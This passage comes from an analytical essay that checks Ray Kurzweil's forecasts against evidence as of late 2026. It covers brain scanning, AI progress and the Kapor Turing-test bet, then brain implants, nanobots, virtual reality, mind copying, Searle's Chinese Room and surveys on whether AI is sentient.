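Kurzweil could reply that he promised only the "computationally relevant features" and that redundancy makes many connections unnecessary, but nobody yet knows which features can be left out. The electron microscope also misses some features that probably matter. It shows where neurons touch, but it gives only indirect evidence of how strongly one neuron affects another and doesn't measure the chemical concentrations Kurzweil wanted.

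Kurzweil told MIT Technology Review in 2000 that he came up with nanobots after people objected that scanners outside the head couldn't resolve such fine detail. The nanobots would bring the scanner right next to the neurons. No such device exists, and even a working one would not get close enough for his argument, because much of the brain's tissue lies 10 or 20 micrometres from the nearest capillary, while a typical connection is less than one micrometre across. Magnetic resonance imaging works on living people, but each point in a typical scan of brain activity covers a cubic millimetre or more, as much tissue as the whole human sample in the table.

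### The genome analogy

Kurzweil bases his comparison with the Human Genome Project on speed. According to the 2008 text, the project would have taken thousands of years at the scanning speed of 20 years earlier, but sequencing capacity doubled every year. When the project finished in 2003, about 8% of the sequence was still missing, and researchers published the rest in 2022.

The genome analogy supports a claim about data collection. A sequencing machine repeats one operation three billion times, so faster machines shorten the job predictably. Understanding what the sequence does is a different kind of work, as Zimmer argued in 2010. Kurzweil acknowledged the difference in *The Ascendance of Science and Technology* (2002), where he compared reverse-engineering the brain with the genome project and granted that scientists had most of the genome's raw data but had not fully reverse-engineered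 the genome.

The roundworm is a direct test. Biologists have had its wiring diagram for 40 years and still can't derive the animal's behaviour from it. For *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, Randi and colleagues (2023) stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses often differed from predictions based on the wiring, partly because neurons also signal through chemicals that spread outside their connections.

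Research on the fruit fly gives Kurzweil more support. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024) describes a simple simulation built from the fly connectome. The simulation predicted which neurons take part in feeding and grooming, and experiments confirmed most of the predictions tested. So a connectome can reveal how particular circuits work, even when the simulated neurons are crude. That is still a long way from extracting general methods that would make a computer more intelligent, and no leading AI system depends on a connectome.

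### AI at the end of 2026

METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) put the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers. It was about an hour in March 2025. METR estimates that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, which is about tenfold a year. If that continued until the end of 2029, models would complete tasks that take a person about 17 working years. Kurzweil's hardware curve slowed sharply just after the year he had forecast, which is a reason not to rely on this trend continuing.

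In mathematics, AI has done what no person had managed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) describes how Alpöge found the proof with the company's model Claude. The proof is written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day.

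The essay's final stage, in which machines "create their own next generation without human intervention", has partly begun. AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that laboratories wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build its successor. The rule would be pointless if models weren't already contributing. But people still direct the work, so the essay's condition isn't met.

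Most of these successes are in fields where a computer can check the answer, which also makes them suitable for reinforcement learning. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between how AI performs on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Business strategies and novels, for example, can't be scored as cleanly as proofs. Whether the software of intelligence is "largely mastered" depends a good deal on how much weight open-ended work gets. However, METR finds that AI is also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

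Robots are further behind. Kurzweil predicted that machines would have the full range of human skills, including physical movement. The AI researcher Ege Erdil expects that in 2027 AI will control robots well enough to do simple jobs such as folding laundry at roughly human speed (Patel, 2026, *AI researchers debate what we should do next*). That forecast is optimistic, even though most adults find folding laundry easy. Moravec pointed out in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers match adults at checkers than to make them match a one-year-old at seeing and moving about. Current training methods add to the difficulty because the internet supplies trillions of words but few records of what a hand feels as it folds a shirt.

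### The bet with Mitchell Kapor

Kurzweil's bet with Kapor provides a practical test of the 2029 forecast. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) agreed that the $20,000 would go to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if no computer had passed the Turing test by 2029, and otherwise to the Kurzweil Foundation. Kapor could picture a machine getting a perfect score on a school exam, which he thought mostly tested recall of facts. But he doubted that a machine could match the imagination of people, whose bodies and emotions shape what they know.

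*A Wager on the Turing Test* (2002) sets out the rules. Three judges each hold two-hour typed conversations with three people and one computer. Each judge then decides which of the four are human and ranks them from least to most human. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

Those terms are much harder to meet than those of the tests that have made headlines. In 2014 a chatbot called Eugene Goostman, posing as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, fooled a third of its judges in five-minute conversations. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil didn't accept this as a pass, even though a pass would have favoured him, and he expected a long period of dubious claims.

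The best-known experiment since then is by Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They recruited 284 students and paid online participants. Each judge held two typed conversations at once for five minutes, one with a person and one with a machine, and then decided which was the person. If the two were indistinguishable, judges would pick the machine as the person half the time.

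| System | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, told to play a shy young internet user | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, given the same role | 56% |
| GPT-4.5, without the role | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without the role | 21% |

When GPT-4.5 played its assigned role, it seemed human to the judges more often than the real people did. But it lost most of its games without the role, so the result measures skill at impersonation as much as intelligence. Five minutes is also little time for a judge to catch a machine in a contradiction or notice that it knows far more than a person would. Kapor's judges would have two hours with each candidate.

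*AI has passed the Turing test* (Rao, 2026) reported in June 2026 that two language models had convinced people they were human. Such reports don't settle the bet, which requires a test under its own rules that nobody appears to have held. As of October 2025, users of the forecasting site Metaculus gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning, in response to a question by Barnett (2020). For a related question about a long test with informed, adversarial judges, their median date was May 2029, shortly before the bet's deadline.

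### Forecasts of human-level AI

Kurzweil has kept the date of 2029 but changed what he predicts for it. In *Ray Kurzweil*, a 2022 episode of the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that computers would pass the Turing test in 2029. He later set a higher standard, telling The Guardian in an interview quoted by ZME Science that AI would match the most skilled humans in most respects by 2029, though it might need a few more years for things like Oscar-winning screenplays and deep philosophical insights. Lifeboat Foundation's *The Singularity Countdown* summarises a still stricter version, in which human-level AI needs expertise in thousands of fields and passing the Turing test is no longer enough. Forecasters under pressure usually lower the standard, so raising it counts in his favour, but a success in 2029 would confirm a different claim from the one in the essay.

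According to TeamDay's *Ray Kurzweil 2029 AGI Prediction*, Kurzweil told the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis in an interview, "I still predict 2029," and added that people would not be convinced in 2026 but might be in 2027 or 2028. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI with the full range of human mental abilities.) A Hungarian news report from September 2026, itmania.hu's *2045-re milliószorosára nőhet az emberi intelligencia egy neves jövőkutató szerint*, repeats the forecast of about 2029. In November he told Fortune, in *Will AI ever attain consciousness?* (2026), that putting language and purpose inside a machine had "already been done".

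The date once looked extreme. In a statement collected on the web page *Ray Kurzweil*, he recalls a conference at Stanford in 2000 where about 80% of several hundred AI experts agreed that human-level AI would come, but thought it would take a hundred years. Some prominent researchers now expect human-level AI sooner than he does. Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gives a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). Legg means a system that can do the mental tasks an ordinary person can, a much lower standard than expertise in thousands of fields.

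Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, says AGI must have the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether a system that knew only what people knew in 1911 could work out general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. Few humans would pass that test. *'It's Soon'* (The Free Press Journal, October 2026) reported that he expects AGI within two to three years, or between late 2028 and late 2029, which nearly matches Kurzweil's date.

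Researchers outside the large laboratories disagree more widely. Patel's other guest, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, sees an over 50% chance that AI will be more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil puts the chance at about 20%. Erdil's median date for the full automation of work is 2040. That would miss the 2008 text's deadline of 2033 but could still fit the 1999 essay's "several decades".

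## The merger: implants, virtual reality and copied minds

Kurzweil expected people to merge with capable machines. The merger would begin with medical implants, followed by implants for healthy people in the 2020s, and then nanobots that produce virtual reality from inside the brain.

### Implants for patients

Doctors already use the medical implants widely. Manufacturers had registered more than a million cochlear implants by 2022. Each bypasses the damaged inner ear and sends sound to the auditory nerve through up to about two dozen electrodes. For Parkinson's disease, surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain that deliver steady pulses. In an American trial of 255 patients, published in 2009, those who had the surgery gained an average of 4.6 hours of good movement a day, while those treated only with drugs gained none. But 40% of the surgical patients had a serious adverse event within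 six months, and one died of a brain haemorrhage.

Kurzweil cited work at Emory University led by the neurologist Philip Kennedy, whose implant let a paralysed man spell about three letters a minute with a cursor. In 2023 researchers at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, at 62 words a minute. At five letters to a word, that is about a hundred times as fast. If these two patients are representative, speed doubled roughly every four years, much slower than the yearly doubling Kurzweil counted on in computing.

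Elon Musk's Neuralink has gone furthest in moving from single patients to larger trials. A surgeon removes a disc of skull, and a robot sews fine threads carrying electrodes into the part of the brain that controls movement. Noland Arbaugh, paralysed from the neck down since 2016, received the first implant in January 2024. Before that, he moved a cursor by tapping a screen with a stick held in his mouth, according to Vance's *The Merge*. Most of the threads pulled out of his brain within weeks, but Neuralink adjusted the software and he kept control of the cursor. In November 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) let the company begin a pivotal trial, the kind that can support an application to sell a device. Silverman's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink Moves Toward Implanting Computer Chips in Human Brain* reported that more than 30 people had taken part in Neuralink's studies by then.

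Synchron, a rival of Neuralink, implants its device without opening the skull. Doctors push a mesh tube carrying 16 electrodes up through the jugular vein until it rests in a blood vessel beside the brain's movement area. The electrodes are further from the neurons than Neuralink's and pick up a coarser signal, which is enough for clicks and simple selections.

| Implant | Patients | Result |
|---|---|---|
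| Speech, Stanford (2023) | 1 | 62 words a minute, 24% of words wrong, from a 125,000-word vocabulary |
| Speech, UC San Francisco (2023) | 1 | 78 words a minute, 25% wrong, from a 1,024-word vocabulary |
| Speech, UC Davis (2024) | 1 | About 32 words a minute, 2.5% wrong, from a 125,000-word vocabulary |
| Cursor, Neuralink (2024) | 1 | 8 bits per second, a measure of speed and accuracy together |
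| Clicks, Synchron (2024) | 6 | No death or lasting disability from the device within a year |

The retinal implant that Kurzweil said was in development also has a successor, PRIMA, made by Science Corporation. It treats people who have lost central vision to age-related macular degeneration. The disease kills the photoreceptors, which turn light into electrical signals, but leaves the next layers of the retina working. A camera on a pair of glasses films the scene, a processor converts the video, and a projector sends it into the eye as near-infrared light (*Media Monitor*, 2026). A chip with 378 pixels under the retina turns the light into electrical pulses that stimulate the surviving cells.

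Surgeons implanted PRIMA in 38 people in its main trial. After a year, 80% had a significant improvement in vision with the device and 84% said they could read letters, numbers and words, according to 财联社's *脑机接口迎重大突破* (2026), a Chinese news report. The glasses can also magnify text, so the implant does not account for all of the improvement. The device went on sale in Europe in July 2026, and a decision in the United States is pending. In October the device's maker, Science Corporation, reported that the benefit had lasted three years (*Science Corp. Announces Long-Term (36 Months) Results of PRIMA BCI Clinical Trial*, 2026).

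### Implants for healthy people

These results in patients do not fulfil the 2020s forecast about "our" senses, because Kurzweil did not mean only patients. In December 1999 he predicted that the implants of the 2020s would "not be just for people with disabilities". No regulator is known to have approved a brain implant for healthy people, and no trial is known to have shown that they benefit from one. Neuralink's *Clinical Trials* lists studies of device control, speech and vision, all for people with severe disabilities.

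Memory research has come closest to enhancement. Kurzweil's example in the 2008 text was Theodore Berger of the University of Southern California, whose circuits imitated the behaviour of groups of neurons. Berger's team later studied the hippocampus, which helps form memories. They recorded the signals entering and leaving one part of it, built a mathematical model that predicted the output from the input, and stimulated the brain with the predicted output while a person tried to remember something.

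In 2018 the team and colleagues at Wake Forest University tested this on eight people with epilepsy, who already had electrodes in their brains to locate the source of their seizures. Short-term memory scores rose by about 37% and scores after a longer delay by about 35%. A study published in 2024 tested a simpler method on 14 patients, using fixed patterns of stimulation meant to represent particular kinds of image. It clearly changed memory in about 22% of the combinations of patient and image type, sometimes for the worse. Many people with epilepsy have impaired memories, so neither study shows how stimulation would affect a healthy memory. The entrepreneur Bryan Johnson founded Kernel in 2016 partly to commercialise Berger's work, then turned to headsets that need no surgery.

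A few healthy people have experimented on themselves. In 2002 Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, had 100 electrodes placed in a nerve in his arm and learned to judge distances from ultrasound signals fed into it. This was arguably a new sense, though the implant was not in his brain. In 2014 Kennedy, who had made the Emory implant, paid to have a surgeon in Belize put electrodes in his own brain so that he could study speech. He temporarily lost the ability to talk. He recorded for some weeks before doctors had to remove the electronics because the wound would not close.

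A healthy person would gain little from today's devices even if the surgery were safe. People talk at around 150 words a minute, about twice the speed of the fastest implant in the table. Neuralink's engineers score about 10 bits per second with an ordinary mouse, while Arbaugh scored 8 with his implant. PRIMA's 378 pixels replace part of the function of a retina, which has about a million nerve fibres leading to the brain.

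The forecast has three years left, and it will almost certainly fail. Neuralink's pivotal trial is for people with ALS, and the company has not said when the trial will finish. Other forecasters were at least as optimistic. Musk estimated in 2017 that people without disabilities could use such implants in eight to ten years. The MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks suggested in MIT Technology Review's *Toward a Brain-Internet Link* that by 2020 ordinary people might accept a wireless internet connection in their heads as readily as laser eye surgery.

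### Surgery and nanobots

In MIT Technology Review's *Brain Implants* (1999), Michael Dertouzos, who headed MIT's Laboratory for Computer Science, welcomed devices that restore hearing or let a paralysed person steer a wheelchair. But he called a brain implant for moving information "a lousy idea". Nobody knew where in the brain a surgeon would attach a chip to convey a concept such as freedom. Even if engineers solved that, he thought, people connected to one another would be unable to hold a thought of their own because everyone else's would interrupt. He also did not believe that anyone would let a surgeon drill into a healthy brain just to download information.

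Kurzweil answered the surgical objection in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), without naming Dertouzos. Nanobots would enter through the bloodstream and leave on command. Because they could be in billions of places at once, they would also do more than an implant in a single location. This answers the objection to surgery but not the other two. The nanobots' designers would still need to know which neurons to stimulate to convey "freedom", and a better connection would make unwanted thoughts harder to shut out.

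Dertouzos was too sure that nobody would volunteer. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey, 20% of Americans said they would want a brain chip that helped them process information faster, and 78% said they would not. Saying yes in a survey is much easier than agreeing to surgery, but a fifth of the population would be a large market.

Kurzweil believed that size was the only obstacle to nanobots. He said in *Partisan Review* (2000) that engineers could already build the devices, though not at the size of a blood cell, and pointed to "smart dust", sensors about a millimetre across with computers inside. In *The Human Machine Merger* (2001), he said that technology was shrinking 5.6-fold in each dimension every decade. At that rate, a one-millimetre device would shrink in three decades to about six micrometres, slightly less than the width of a red blood cell, which fits his date of 2030.

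Robots have shrunk much more slowly than Kurzweil predicted. In December 2025 researchers at the universities of Pennsylvania and Michigan presented what they called the smallest fully programmable autonomous robots, which swim, sense temperature and run on light. They measure about 200 by 300 by 50 micrometres, which is too large to enter a capillary, and each has some 30,000 times the volume of a red blood cell. At Kurzweil's rate, robots would have been about 13 micrometres long by then.

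Engineers have come closer to a surgery-free implant by using living cells instead of a robot to carry it. In 2025 a team at MIT attached electronic devices smaller than a cell to immune cells and injected them into mice. The cells carried the devices through the blood to an inflamed part of the brain, where near-infrared light from outside the head powered the devices to stimulate nearby neurons. The method supports Kurzweil's idea that the bloodstream could deliver an implant, but the devices have no computer, cannot steer themselves and have not been tried in people.

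### Virtual reality by 2030

Kurzweil expected to meet a friend by 2030 in a virtual Mozambican game preserve that would seem "compellingly real". The essay does not specify what equipment this would take. In the Business 2.0 essay, he described nanobots that would block the signals from the eyes, ears and skin and substitute signals from the virtual world. When the user tried to walk, the nanobots would intercept the brain's commands, keep the real legs still and move the virtual ones.

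He also expected a simpler technology to come first. In the 2000 talk, he predicted that by about 2010 glasses and contact lenses would write images directly on the retina and surround the wearer with a virtual scene. Headsets now create such scenes with small screens and lenses, but they are bulkier than he predicted and came later. Contact lenses have not succeeded so far. Mojo Vision tested a prototype in 2022 but stopped developing it the next year.

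Virtual sight and sound are fairly close to what the forecast requires. Samsung's Galaxy XR, on sale since October 2025, has 3,552 pixels across per eye and a field of view of about 109 degrees, which gives about 33 pixels per degree. A person with normal vision can distinguish about 60 pixels per degree and sees roughly 200 degrees from side to side. Headphones place sounds convincingly in space, and Apple's Vision Pro shows a caller as a moving 3D likeness. By 2030, two friends who are willing to wear headsets could well find a virtual game preserve compelling.

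Touch is much further behind. Ordinary controllers only vibrate, and gloves that press on the fingertips are still expensive equipment for laboratories and companies. These gloves cannot reproduce an object's weight or the warmth of another body, which matters because Scientific American's 2008 text promises "any type of experience", including sex, at any distance.

Signals sent straight to the brain are cruder still, but they can be useful. At the University of Pittsburgh, researchers gave a paralysed man a sense of touch by stimulating his brain whenever a robotic hand he controlled touched something. His typical time for picking up and moving an object fell from about 21 seconds to 10. In Spain, a blind woman with 96 electrodes in the visual part of her brain saw spots of light and could recognise some letters. Nobody has replaced all of a person's sensory input, and the nanobot version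 of the forecast is out of reach in the three years left.

### The two Rays

Kurzweil also considered a merger that leaves the body behind, in which someone scans a brain in enough detail to produce a mind file and runs it on a suitable computer. This requires understanding how small groups of neurons work, but not how the whole brain thinks. Kurzweil (2000) used 2035 as the date for copying himself this way. The scans discussed in the previous section make that date very unlikely, but the philosophical problem does not depend on it.

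In the essay, a copy of Kurzweil's mind remembers growing up in Queens, studying at MIT, walking into a scanner and waking up in the machine. It is delighted that the technology works. The original Kurzweil is still alive in his old body. Kurzweil asks whether the copy is conscious and whether it is really him, but he answers neither question.

Even if the copy is fully conscious, it could still be a new person with Ray's memories, like a twin who shared his past up to the moment of scanning. If the original stubs his toe after the scan, the copy feels nothing. In his review, Searle imagined a million copies and asked which of them could vote, own his house or be married to his wife.

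If copy A and copy B are both Ray, they must be the same person, yet they can be in different rooms thinking different thoughts. Having Ray's memories and personality therefore cannot be enough to make someone Ray. The philosopher Derek Parfit accepted this in the 1980s and concluded that identity matters less than people suppose. On his view, Ray should care that someone carries on his memories and plans, whether or not that person is strictly him. This may comfort some people, but Ray would still have reason to object if the technician proposed to destroy the original.

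If implants take over the brain's work bit by bit, no duplicate is created, and there is one continuous person throughout, at least as far as anyone can tell. That suggests an answer to Kurzweil's question about what would separate a vastly enhanced brain from an enhanced copy. The two might behave identically, but only the enhanced brain would have an unbroken history as the person it claims to be.

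### Searle's objection

Searle mainly attacked the assumption that the copy, or any computer, would be conscious. He argued in The New York Review of Books that a computer manipulates symbols according to rules, and that the symbols mean something only to the people who use it. He imagined a man who cannot play chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass in symbols that, unknown to him, represent positions on a board. He looks up which symbols to pass back, and wins. Searle argued that if following the rules does not make the man understand chess, it does not make a computer understand chess either. The example adapts his 1980 Chinese Room argument, in which the man answers questions in Chinese without knowing the language.

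Searle added that simulating a process does not reproduce it. A computer model of a stomach cannot digest a pizza, and he saw no reason why a model of a brain should be conscious. He thought an artificial brain could in principle be conscious if it had the same power to cause consciousness as real brains, but that running the right program would not guarantee that power.

In a reply printed with Searle's response in The New York Review of Books the following month, Kurzweil argued that the man is only one part of the system. Any understanding would belong to the whole system, including the program and the vast quantity of notes the man would need. Kurzweil pointed out that he understands English though none of his neurons does. He also rejected the choice between a simulation and the real thing. He meant a "functionally equivalent re-creation", like an artificial stomach that really could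 digest a pizza. In a longer reply, excerpted by Angelica (2001) in *RE*, he argued that by Searle's reasoning the human brain would not understand anything either.

The argument about neurons exposes a gap in the Chinese Room, because a whole can have abilities that its parts lack. The artificial stomach helps less, because engineers can check whether it produces what digestion produces, but with consciousness they can check only behaviour. Searle made this point in his response, asking whether "functionally equivalent" meant acting as if conscious or actually causing conscious states, which Kurzweil had not specified in his letter. The two can differ, since a pocket calculator gives the same answers as a person doing sums but has none of the person's thoughts.

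Searle's argument also has a gap. He wrote that scientists have very little idea how the brain causes consciousness, so he could not identify what a computer lacks. His case rests on the intuition that nothing in the room understands Chinese. Language models are now close to a real version of the room. They answer questions in fluent Chinese by calculating with numbers that stand for fragments of text, and philosophers still disagree about whether they understand the language.

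### Machines that claim to have feelings

Kurzweil predicted that machines would make "very convincing" claims to have feelings and that people would accept these claims in practice. "They'll get mad if we don't," he added. Searle had already replied that any programmer can make a computer print "I am conscious". Searle was asking whether people would be right to believe such claims, which is compatible with Kurzweil's prediction that they would believe them.

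Anthis and colleagues reported in 2025 that one in five American adults surveyed in 2023 thought some AI systems were already sentient, meaning able to have feelings. Dreksler and colleagues, also in 2025, reported estimates from 838 American adults and 582 AI researchers. The typical member of the public saw a 5% chance that an AI with subjective experience existed in 2024, and the typical researcher saw a 1% chance. Their estimates for such an AI existing by 2034 were 30% and 25%, respectively.

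The wording of the question has a large effect on the results. In a survey of 300 Americans published in 2024, Colombatto and Fleming found that 67% allowed at least some possibility that ChatGPT had experiences, but they asked for a rating on a scale and counted even very low ratings. All three surveys took place before today's much more capable models came out, so the number of believers may have grown.

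What a chatbot writes can affect how conscious it seems to people. In a 2025 study by Kang and colleagues, 123 people rated passages written by the model Claude 3 Opus. The model seemed more conscious to them when it reflected on its own thinking or expressed emotions, and less so when it mostly displayed knowledge. Developers can train a model to talk about its feelings or to deny having any, so they have a good deal of control over whether Kurzweil's prediction comes true.

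For the same reason, a model's own statements are poor evidence. Human writing is also full of sincere descriptions of feelings, which a model can imitate whether or not it has any. In 2025, researchers at the company AE Studio weakened a language model's internal patterns associated with deception, and the model claimed to have experiences more often. This could mean that the model normally hides them, but it could equally mean that it fell back on the way people write about themselves.

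Researchers can at least test whether a model's reports about itself are accurate. In an experiment Anthropic published in October 2025, Jack Lindsey inserted the pattern for a concept into a model's internal activity and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20% of the time. This is evidence of a limited ability to monitor itself, which a system could have without feeling anything.
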